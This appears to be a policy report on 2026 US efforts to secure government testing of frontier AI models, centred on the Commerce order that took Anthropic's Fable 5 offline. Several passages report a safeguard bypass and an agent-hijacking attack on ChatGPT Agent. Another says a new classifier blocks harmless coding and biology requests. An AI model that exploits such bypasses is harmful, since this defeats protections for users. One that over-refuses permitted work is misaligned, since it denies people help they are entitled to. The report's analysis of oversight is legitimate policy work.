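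The bypass is the weakest part of the case. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same weaknesses as Fable 5. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

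The Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 before release and found no significant concerns, according to the New York Times. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although another source close to the company said only that the government had not objected. A White House official said the National Security Agency had been shown Amazon's findings, but the New York Times reported that the agency's officials took no part in Friday's decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later testified that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global.

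The security case seems strong enough to justify a pause of a few days, but it weakened as people had time to compare Fable 5 with models that stayed on sale.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It often does this by publishing rules, but it can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a named item or activity. The requirement applies immediately. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nvidia received some in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just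 Security called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, § 744.22, lets BIS restrict exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users would obtain the models, but he applied the restriction to people from every country and did not specify the intelligence uses. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that provision's public notice process. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), also asked for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for lifting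 it.

Whether ordinary use of a model counts as an export is a harder question. Suppose an engineer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to check some code. Anthropic's servers receive the prompt and send back an answer, but the model's weights stay on the servers. For the controls to apply to a French citizen doing the same thing in Boston, the exchange would have to count as a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States.

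BIS had long treated the remote use of software as a service rather than an export, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies rely on and that remained on the bureau's website. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote access, although Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power it believes an agency already has.

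Commerce has three plausible replies:

- Distillation could make access nearly as valuable as the model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of extracting its models' abilities by asking them huge numbers of questions.
- The answers might be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably covers some answers about cyberattacks.
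- The weights are the technology itself, so BIS could restrict which foreign employees handle them.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers the distillation argument with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The argument about answers is better, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not name the controlled items the models would help someone make or use. The argument about weights is the strongest, but it covers only some of Anthropic's staff, not its ordinary customers.

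Rozenshtein thought the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The order seems hard to defend as it applied to ordinary users' access, which was where it mattered most. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had less reason to decide whether they had been lawful.

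### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick made the first concession, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees could use it too, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 stayed offline. This let Lutnick reward progress while keeping most of his leverage. He addressed the letter granting access to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, with whom officials had fallen out.

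On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's analysis lists three commitments by Anthropic in Lutnick's letter: to look for security risks and fix them, to cooperate with officials on protocols and standards for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. None expressly mentions pre-release testing or a right to see evaluation results, though "protocols" could cover both. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

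Anthropic made more specific promises in its own announcement the same day:

| Subject | What Anthropic promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security | Who decides whether a model qualifies |
| Early access | "Expanded" access to models and their safeguards before broad release | The number of days, and whether testers get a reduced-safeguard version |
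| Sharing of findings | Notice of significant bypasses and misuse, and threat reports before publication | The results of its own capability tests |
| Help for testers | Staff to work beside them, and computing power | How much of either |
| Release decisions | Nothing | Whether a launch waits for the findings |

The announcement therefore included earlier government testing and some evaluation results, since a newly discovered bypass is a finding about a model's safeguards. It contained no promise to share the raw scores or failed runs from the company's own tests.

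It is less clear how much of this Anthropic offered because of the order. Anthropic said its list combined existing work with new proposals, and the company had been working with US officials on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic had also spent the ten weeks before the announcement helping officials develop the approach behind Executive Order 14409, so it might have offered wider access that summer anyway. The announcement is also a public statement by one side, and neither the government nor Anthropic published a signed agreement with fuller terms.

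The change to the product is easier to attribute to the order. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, an AI-based filter. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the relaunch, users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding and had blocked basic biology questions.

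### The order as a bargaining move

Anthropic refused a request on Friday afternoon but obeyed an order that night. In February it had risked losing billions of dollars rather than give up two limits on military use. The demands in June were much easier to accept. Anthropic disputed the facts, but it already supported outside testing, and it said in its statement on the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Disobeying the order could also have led to prosecution, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would not welcome the risk of the government switching off the company's products.

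The order also made the government's requests to other developers harder to refuse. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the administration asked it to. The timing suggests that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's experience, but doesn't prove it. Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). "Approve" was an odd word to use, because less than a month earlier the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

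The government might have obtained the same fix with less disruption. By Anthropic's account, officials gave only verbal evidence of the bypass and the letter did not explain their specific concern, which would have made the fault hard to repair. Officials did spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic first, and Amodei's confidence probably hardened their view. But they could have shown him the report, named the penalty and given him until Monday. If waiting that long seemed too dangerous, they could have asked for a 72-hour shutdown and promised to review the evidence with the company during it. Neither offer was certain to work, since Amodei didn't think the bypass was serious, but each would have given him something specific to accept.

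The dispute also hurt many people who had no part in it. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The companies using Mythos 5 to repair their own software lost access for two weeks or more, as did partners in allied countries. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that many customers' contracts provide for brief outages or permanent loss of a service, but not for an 18-day suspension by the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said that suddenly removing America's best models from foreign use had undercut the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Foreign governments that had planned to rely on those models now had a reason to develop or buy others.

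It is harder to judge how much legal credibility the government lost. It reduced its chance of losing in court by withdrawing the controls early, so developers still can't be sure that a second order would fail. But their lawyers now know the government's legal theory and can prepare a challenge in advance. A judge who rejected that theory might also narrow the powers BIS uses for more conventional exports, such as chips.

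One problem was that the two sides had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in Amazon's report would score close to zero on the first measure. A government could use such a scale to decide whether a problem justifies a phone call or an order. The government should probably have its own testers check the scores, because the companies drafting the scale would have an interest in low ones.

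## Assuring developers that cooperation will not be used against them

Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before release, but three days after the launch the Commerce Department issued the order that took it offline. A developer deciding whether to share its next model could reasonably conclude that cooperation gives it little protection. In the compliance condition, that belief raises $g$, the chance of suffering the penalty even after complying, and so reduces the government's leverage, $(p - g)S$. If officials respond with a stronger threat, they may raise $g$ further.

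### The assurance dilemma

A threat meant to change someone's behaviour combines a promise to punish refusal with a promise not to punish compliance. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that even severe and believable threats fail when the target doubts the second promise. Steps that strengthen the first promise often weaken the second, which he calls the assurance dilemma.

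The taxi firm, for instance, could prove it was serious by signing a supply contract with another dealer. The first dealer would then believe the threat, but he would also wonder whether the firm had already decided to leave. An agency that arranges a replacement for a developer's model gives the developer the same doubt.

The invented developer facing a $3 billion penalty would accept a testing window of up to 45 days with $p$ at 0.25 and $g$ at 0.05. Suppose officials then attack the company in public. The developer raises its estimate of $p$ to 0.40, but it also suspects a grudge and raises its estimate of $g$ to 0.25. Although the threat is now more believable, the leverage falls from $600 million to $450 million, and the longest acceptable window shrinks to 37.5 days.

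In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book on coercion, Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect to be punished whether or not it complies. The state making the threat may want to punish the target anyway and be using the demand as a pretext. It may have attached several demands to one penalty, so that meeting one does not avert the penalty. Its allies or other parts of its own government, which Pauly calls spoilers, may be able to punish the target by themselves. Or the state may learn something from the concession that makes it want more.

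He suggests giving each demand its own penalty, winning over the spoilers or keeping them out of the talks, and showing the target what the other side already knows. His simplest example of failure is WannaCry, a 2017 attack in which hackers locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. Victims had little reason to think paying would get their files back, and a week later only about 300 had paid.

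### Four nuclear programmes

Pauly's main evidence comes from attempts to stop countries building nuclear weapons. South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s, with its leaders believing that sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever they did about the bomb. Iraq destroyed its weapons programme after the Gulf War, but admitted only to what it thought the United States already knew. When the sanctions stayed in place, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he stopped making concessions.

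In the successful cases, governments worked harder to reassure the other side. In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi feared that the United States and Britain would disarm Libya and then attack it anyway. The two governments kept people who might derail the talks out of them. They also privately showed him intelligence from inside the A. Q. Khan network, a black market in nuclear technology, so that he would know a confession would reveal little to them. Iran accepted limits in 2015 after the Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. Neither assurance lasted. American and British air power helped to topple Qaddafi in 2011, and the Trump administration reimposed the nuclear sanctions on Iran in 2018.

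*When Do Threats Work?*, the book's introduction, suggests that American officials neglect assurances. US National Security Strategy documents contain on average 13 times as many threats as assurances. Different counts put the success rate of US threats at 18%, 29% or 31%.

In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus (2017) built a model in which threats are useful in most disputes because they win a state a better deal within the bargaining range. Assurances are necessary only when war would otherwise follow, either because power is shifting or because the two sides place too little value on a compromise. By this reasoning, a developer that gains from free expert testing needs little reassurance. But power probably shifts towards a government that spends a year learning how a developer works, so the exception for shifting power may cover many access bargains.

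Some facts in Pauly's own cases also don't fit neatly with his argument about assurance. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to assure it. He notes that this concession was only partial. He says South Africa later dismantled its arsenal because its white leaders refused to hand nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government, a motive unrelated to assurance. He also accepts that some threats fail simply because the demand is too large. The Pentagon's ultimatum may have been one of these, since outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic refused out of distrust of the Pentagon and how much because it would not give up its two limits on any terms.

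Researchers also disagree about what makes an assurance believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that power strengthens threats and undermines promises of restraint, so a powerful state needs a record of holding back. Its evidence comes from a survey experiment on how Americans respond to an imagined dispute with China, a setting quite different from a company's decision about whether to trust a government. Pauly thinks other signals can make up for a bad record, since Iran signed its nuclear deal four years after Qaddafi's fall.

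### Four fears and the record of 2026

A developer that shares a model early may fear that its weights or trade secrets will leak, that test results will reach rivals or the press, that officials will use the findings to block the model's release, and that they will demand more next time. The events of 2026 support some of these fears more than others.

The evidence is weakest for leaks of model weights. NIST announced that CAISI's agreements let evaluators from across government take part, and each additional team increases the risk that a secret could leak. But none of the year's main disputes began with a theft from a government tester. This is only modestly reassuring, because an agency that lost a developer's secrets would have good reason not to disclose the loss.

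Results and private conversations are harder to keep confidential. In June, newspapers described the calls between officials and Dario Amodei within days and reported that Commerce's tests of Fable 5 had raised no significant concerns. That finding helped Anthropic, but an unfavorable one could have become public the same way. Customers may also press for results. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* advises corporate buyers that AI vendors should be able to say whether they have submitted a model and on what terms.

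The government also buys AI models. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, test models before agencies use them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A developer that shows CAISI its model's weaknesses is therefore showing them to an adviser to one of its largest potential customers. There is no public evidence that pre-release findings have reached government buyers, but a careful developer would want a written promise that they won't.

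Kessler's testimony in July made the fear of a blocked release more reasonable. A House committee pressed Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, on whether his staff had done their own analysis before the June order. He replied that assessment was the job of another part of the department, and cited CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He did not say that CAISI's tests had led to the order, and the reported result of the tests before release suggests that they had not. But his bureau can restrict a model, and he had named CAISI, where testing is voluntary, as the place where Commerce judges a model's risks. Developers could reasonably infer that what they show CAISI may inform the next order.

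Kessler also said that an "is informed" letter, unlike an export licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Because fewer people can stop Commerce, its threats are more believable, but a developer has less protection from a hasty decision. The lack of sign-off helps assure developers in one way, because Commerce can also lift a restriction by itself, as Lutnick did on 30 June.

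Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. His answer implies that the bureau will not use those tools against companies that do follow it. Anthropic's experience makes this harder to believe, though the order's framework did not yet exist when Commerce acted against Fable 5.

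### Who chooses the first recipients

The best evidence that developers are right to fear growing demands also dates from July. Anthropic and OpenAI had each decided which organisations would get their strongest cybersecurity models first, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the White House had taken over this decision. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts. Another account in the report gave the job to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week to work with private companies to find and fix software weaknesses.

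A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, calling all testing and meetings "voluntary" and saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the claim about partner lists but relied on CNBC, so it does not independently confirm CNBC's report.

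Both accounts could be partly true. A company may formally draw up its own list while knowing which names officials would object to. In late June, Lutnick had already decided who could receive Mythos 5, but he did so while relaxing an export order, so his decision is weak evidence about ordinary releases. Under the executive order, the government had sought only a part in choosing trusted partners. If CNBC's sources were right, that role grew into a veto in about six weeks. The report is plausible but unproven, because it relies on unnamed sources and was flatly denied.

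Fear of slowing American companies may do more than any promise to keep officials from asking for too much. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, who had blamed Amodei for the June dispute, now warned, "This is how you lose the AI race."

### Making the promise believable

One of Pauly's remedies, showing the other side that you already know its secrets, suits model testing badly. Washington and London could do this with Qaddafi, but a pre-deployment test is meant to discover things that nobody knows, including the developer. Officials therefore can't promise that the results won't change their minds. They can agree beforehand what each kind of result will lead to, so that a minor weakness is reported only to the developer's engineers and a severe one delays the launch while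 they fix it.

The executive order promises confidentiality terms but gives developers no way to enforce them. A contract with damages for leaks would be stronger, although money wouldn't recover stolen weights. It is safer to limit what the testers hold. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods might let a developer keep its weights private and the government keep its test questions private, but they can't stop an official from acting on the final score.

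Separating testers from enforcers deals with that problem more directly. CAISI and Kessler's bureau were both part of Lutnick's department, so a rule against sharing findings between them would have lasted only as long as he supported it. A statute would be harder to undo. Pauly proposes another kind of separation for sanctions, with one Treasury office to impose them and another to lift them. Between 2009 and 2019, the Treasury added twice as many names to its sanctions lists as it removed. An office at Commerce for lifting orders could tell a developer what would end an order and confirm when the developer had done enough.

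To keep one dispute from affecting another, an agreement could bar officials from using test findings in procurement decisions or arguments over military contracts. Anthropic would have valued this in 2026, when it was fighting the Pentagon in court while negotiating with Commerce. But Commerce cannot bind the Pentagon, so the promise would have to come from the White House or Congress. It would also be hard to enforce, because an official who learned of a fault during testing could look for it again in the released product and claim to have discovered it there.

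If a government publishes its criteria, developers can hold officials to them. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government uses some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can later examine. Cyber tests need more secrecy than car tests because attackers would study the questions, but the government could still publish what happens to a model that fails.

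Pauly also recommends fixed end dates for sanctions, but in a bargain over access their effect depends on the terms of renewal. The invented order costs a developer $30 million a day and would last 60 days if the developer held out. Its $1.65 billion of leverage depended on the developer trusting officials to lift the order five days after an agreement. With a plain 14-day limit, the leverage would be only $270 million even if the developer trusted that promise, because it could simply wait for the order to expire. Suppose instead that the order expires after 14 days unless officials certify in writing that the developer is still refusing. A developer that agrees on the first day then loses 14 days at most, even if officials break their promise to act sooner, while one that refuses still expects to lose 60, so the leverage is $1.38 billion. Officials have to certify honestly, so a court or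 an inspector outside the agency should be able to check the certificate.

Developers' existing remedy is judicial review, which has worked unevenly. Judge Lin suspended several measures against Anthropic within weeks, but the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's other designation in place. Commerce withdrew the June order before a court had ruled on it. Stronger review also illustrates the dilemma, because a company that expects a judge to block an unjustified penalty will lower its estimates of both $g$ and $p$. The government loses little when its evidence is good, since review mostly weakens penalties that officials can't defend.

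### The Federation of American Scientists' design

A Federation of American Scientists proposal, written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu in October 2026, combines independent assessors with published criteria for trusted partners. The Pentagon would designate the assessors from federally funded research centres such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute or a security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. When a developer submitted a model, one of these centres would assess it before the government reached a decision.

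Agencies with security clearances would still decide whether the model was covered. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and the government decides whether to authorise it. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. One criterion might be that a company runs part of the power grid and has staff who can repair the flaws a model finds.

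An assessor's report would make arbitrary decisions more awkward, since officials who overruled it would have to contradict a written technical finding. The centres' sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of developers' money. This independence also addresses a complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which says that AI safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose.

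The design protects a developer less if it fears the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, would pick the assessors and already pays them. Letting the developer choose among several approved centres would help a little. Published partner criteria look more useful. If they had existed in spring 2026, Anthropic could have used them to check the 50 or so organisations it added to the Mythos list, and the White House would have had to give reasons for rejecting any qualified company in July. But the proposal would not have prevented the June order, because it rested on export-control powers and a bypass that researchers found after release.

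### Whether testers should be able to stop a release

A government can also promise developers too much protection. If testers find that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and their agreement forbids anyone to act on the finding, the test protects nobody and may do harm, because the developer could tell customers that the government had examined the model. Anthropic had more reason than most to want immunity, but it asked only that the power to block a release be "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

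A more sensible promise is that a developer will be better off revealing a fault than hiding it. Let $F$ be the cost to the developer if a fault comes out in testing, $H$ the cost if officials discover later that it hid the fault, and $d$ the chance that they do. Revealing it is at least as good for the developer when

$$F \leq dH$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing a fault causes 20 extra days of delay at $20 million a day, or $400 million, while hiding it brings a $3 billion penalty if it is discovered. The developer is then better off disclosing if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 13%. If officials tend to respond to bad findings with open-ended shutdowns that cost $1.8 billion, that threshold rises to 60%. Officials who react harshly to honest disclosure therefore have to rely much more on catching concealment.

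Some faults will take longer than 20 days to fix, and no government should promise to allow the release of a dangerous model on a fixed date. Governments can still promise to name the official who decides, show the developer the evidence, and let the developer respond before the launch date passes.

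## Getting competing developers to agree together

A developer that trusts every promise officials make may still refuse a 30-day testing window, because a rival could launch during that time and take its customers. The cost of complying ($c$ in the compliance condition) therefore depends on what other developers do. It may be small if they also wait and very large if they don't. A company can honestly say it would accept certain terms if everyone did, and still turn them down when officials approach it alone.

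### Two developers with the same launch date

Suppose two developers plan to launch equally good models on the same day, and the government asks each to wait 30 days for testing. The figures that follow are invented. Testing saves each developer that takes part $150 million by finding faults that would cost more to fix later. If both wait, each loses only $50 million in sales, because most customers wait too. A developer that waits alone loses $400 million in sales, $300 million of it to its rival.

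The table gives A's result and then B's, in millions of dollars:

| | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | +100, +100 | −250, +300 |
| **A refuses** | +300, −250 | 0, 0 |

If developer B accepts, developer A makes $300 million by refusing and only $100 million by accepting. If B refuses, A loses $250 million by accepting and nothing by refusing. A does better by refusing either way, and so does B. Both therefore refuse, and each misses the $100 million it would have made if both had accepted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. To overcome it with threats alone, officials would have to threaten each developer with a loss of more than $250 million.

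Now suppose the agreement takes effect only once both have signed:

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | +100, +100 | 0, 0 |
| **A does not sign** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Signing can no longer leave A worse off, and it brings A $100 million if B signs too. Officials therefore don't need a threat to get the signatures, but they may need one to stop developers from breaking the agreement. A developer that launches early while its rival waits still makes $300 million instead of $100 million, so the expected penalty has to exceed $200 million. If officials would catch only half of such breaches, the penalty itself has to exceed $400 million.

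Real developers release several models a year, so one that cheats may find that its rivals won't wait next time. That risk could hold an agreement together with a smaller penalty. But rivals that privately agreed to delay their products might face an antitrust case, which is a reason for the government to propose the condition, ideally with authorisation from Congress.

Requiring every developer to sign before the agreement takes effect also gives each one a veto. With five or six companies, the last to sign could demand special terms. The government could instead let the agreement start once the closest rivals have signed, and accept that outsiders will win some customers during the delay. In this example, the signatories still gain as long as outsiders take less than $100 million from each of them.

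### What governments can offer

Governments can also make taking part more valuable, most directly by finding faults the developer missed. In the clearest public case, in July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software for its user. According to OpenAI, the testers found two security weaknesses that, combined with a way of hijacking the agent, would have let an attacker control the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found these faults after release, so the case supports expert testing more than it supports testing before launch. That year, Britain's AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic patched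 weaknesses that government testers had found in its safeguards.

There is less public evidence for 2026. After GAO's covert tests of four released products, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) described their work to strengthen safeguards, according to MeriTalk, but this doesn't establish that they closed the gaps GAO's investigators had used. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent leader and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It may be too small to test several companies' models at once, which it would have to do if they all agreed to wait together. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

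Developers can't buy classified information about threats. An intelligence agency might know, for instance, which company's weights a foreign government is trying to steal. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it is "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights from American companies. If he is right, a specific warning could be worth more to a developer than the test. Officials could reserve such warnings for companies that sign the agreement, but that would leave other companies' customers exposed.

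Government contracts are easier to withhold, but they may not be large enough. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, less than the $250 million the hypothetical developer loses by waiting alone. If only signatories can win a contract, the offer is also a threat to developers that don't sign.

The industry badly wants protection from conflicting rules, and providing it would cost the government little. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests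 on the group's own assumptions.

Officials negotiating for access may not be able to promise developers protection from state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate them himself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Developers offered a single national rulebook would be wise to assume that only Congress can deliver it.

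### Parallel agreements and the missing signature

The five developers with CAISI agreements in May 2026 had each signed separately. Axios notes that CAISI announced the three newest agreements a day after reports that the administration might require clearance for new models. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* links the signings to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and calls it unsurprising that most companies preferred a deal. A threat to every developer can partly replace a joint agreement, because each company can expect its rivals to sign for the same reason.

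But with parallel agreements, a developer can't be sure that its rivals bear the same burden. CAISI has not published the full terms, so Microsoft, for example, can't easily check whether Google supplies equally early versions or allows as much time for testing. Nothing public suggests that one company's duties depend on another's compliance.

Meta was the only major American developer without such an agreement, according to a New York Times report relayed on 24 June 2026 by Stanciuc (2026) in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. Officials had been emailing their requests to the company, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. Meta's spokesman, Francis Brennan, said the company shared the administration's goals, was "working through the details" and hoped "to sign the agreement soon".

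There was no public indication by early December that Meta had signed, and no terms had been published. It may have signed without announcing it, since neither side has to publish an agreement.

Meta's reasons for holding out aren't public either. Its newest model at the time, Muse Spark, was somewhat weaker than its rivals' best, and a delay may be especially harmful to a company trying to catch up. While its rivals submit to testing, Meta is in the position of the developer that refuses while the other accepts. That doesn't prove Meta was exploiting the position, because the dispute could have concerned confidentiality or some other detail. The emails also put only mild pressure on Meta, at least until the press reported them.

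### The accord of 29 September

Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, alongside Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page on which the companies voluntarily accept four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor each model during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
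- An internal team checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The six companies made these commitments together and in public, so none had to go first. But the accord does not delay anybody's launch or give the government a model to test, so it did not have to solve the problem in the payoff table. Each company's reports go to its own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both comply after audits of very different quality. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, did not sign.

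The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits the companies to the controls "regardless of whether this is required". The quoted passages don't release a company from its promises if a rival ignores its own. The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to write the steps into law. According to CNA, they promised at the 3 December meeting to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by the end of the month. So far the accord mainly commits the companies to supervising themselves, but it could become the kind of joint agreement that changes developers' incentives if their talks produced a shared test, a shared waiting period and a penalty.

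### What three states require

A statute can bind every covered developer at once, including any that would not agree voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish the frameworks they use to manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They don't have to publish raw scores or hire an auditor. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, which gives officials some information about models that customers can't yet buy.

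New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Tam explains in *United States* that Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. These audits check whether a company has met its obligations. They could reveal that it skipped a promised test, but officials would not necessarily learn what the model can do.

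None of the three laws appears to let a state agency test a model before release. They do make some evaluation results available without a negotiation, which helps a government that lacks its own testers. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is probably enough to make a large company publish a report. It would be far too small to enforce a waiting period in the invented example, where breaking the agreement is worth $200 million.

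### The bills before Congress

Federal proposals go further, but none had become law by early December. The main ones differ over who could halt a model and what would happen to state law:

| Proposal | Checks on developers | Who could halt a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
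| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Safety frameworks, outside checks and incident reports | The government, under a targeted emergency power | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Company tests, public reports and reviews by registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some state laws on the same subjects |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act together. Its emergency power covers development and internal use as well as release, and applies when a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan has since proposed a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits for recursive self-improvement,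 in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

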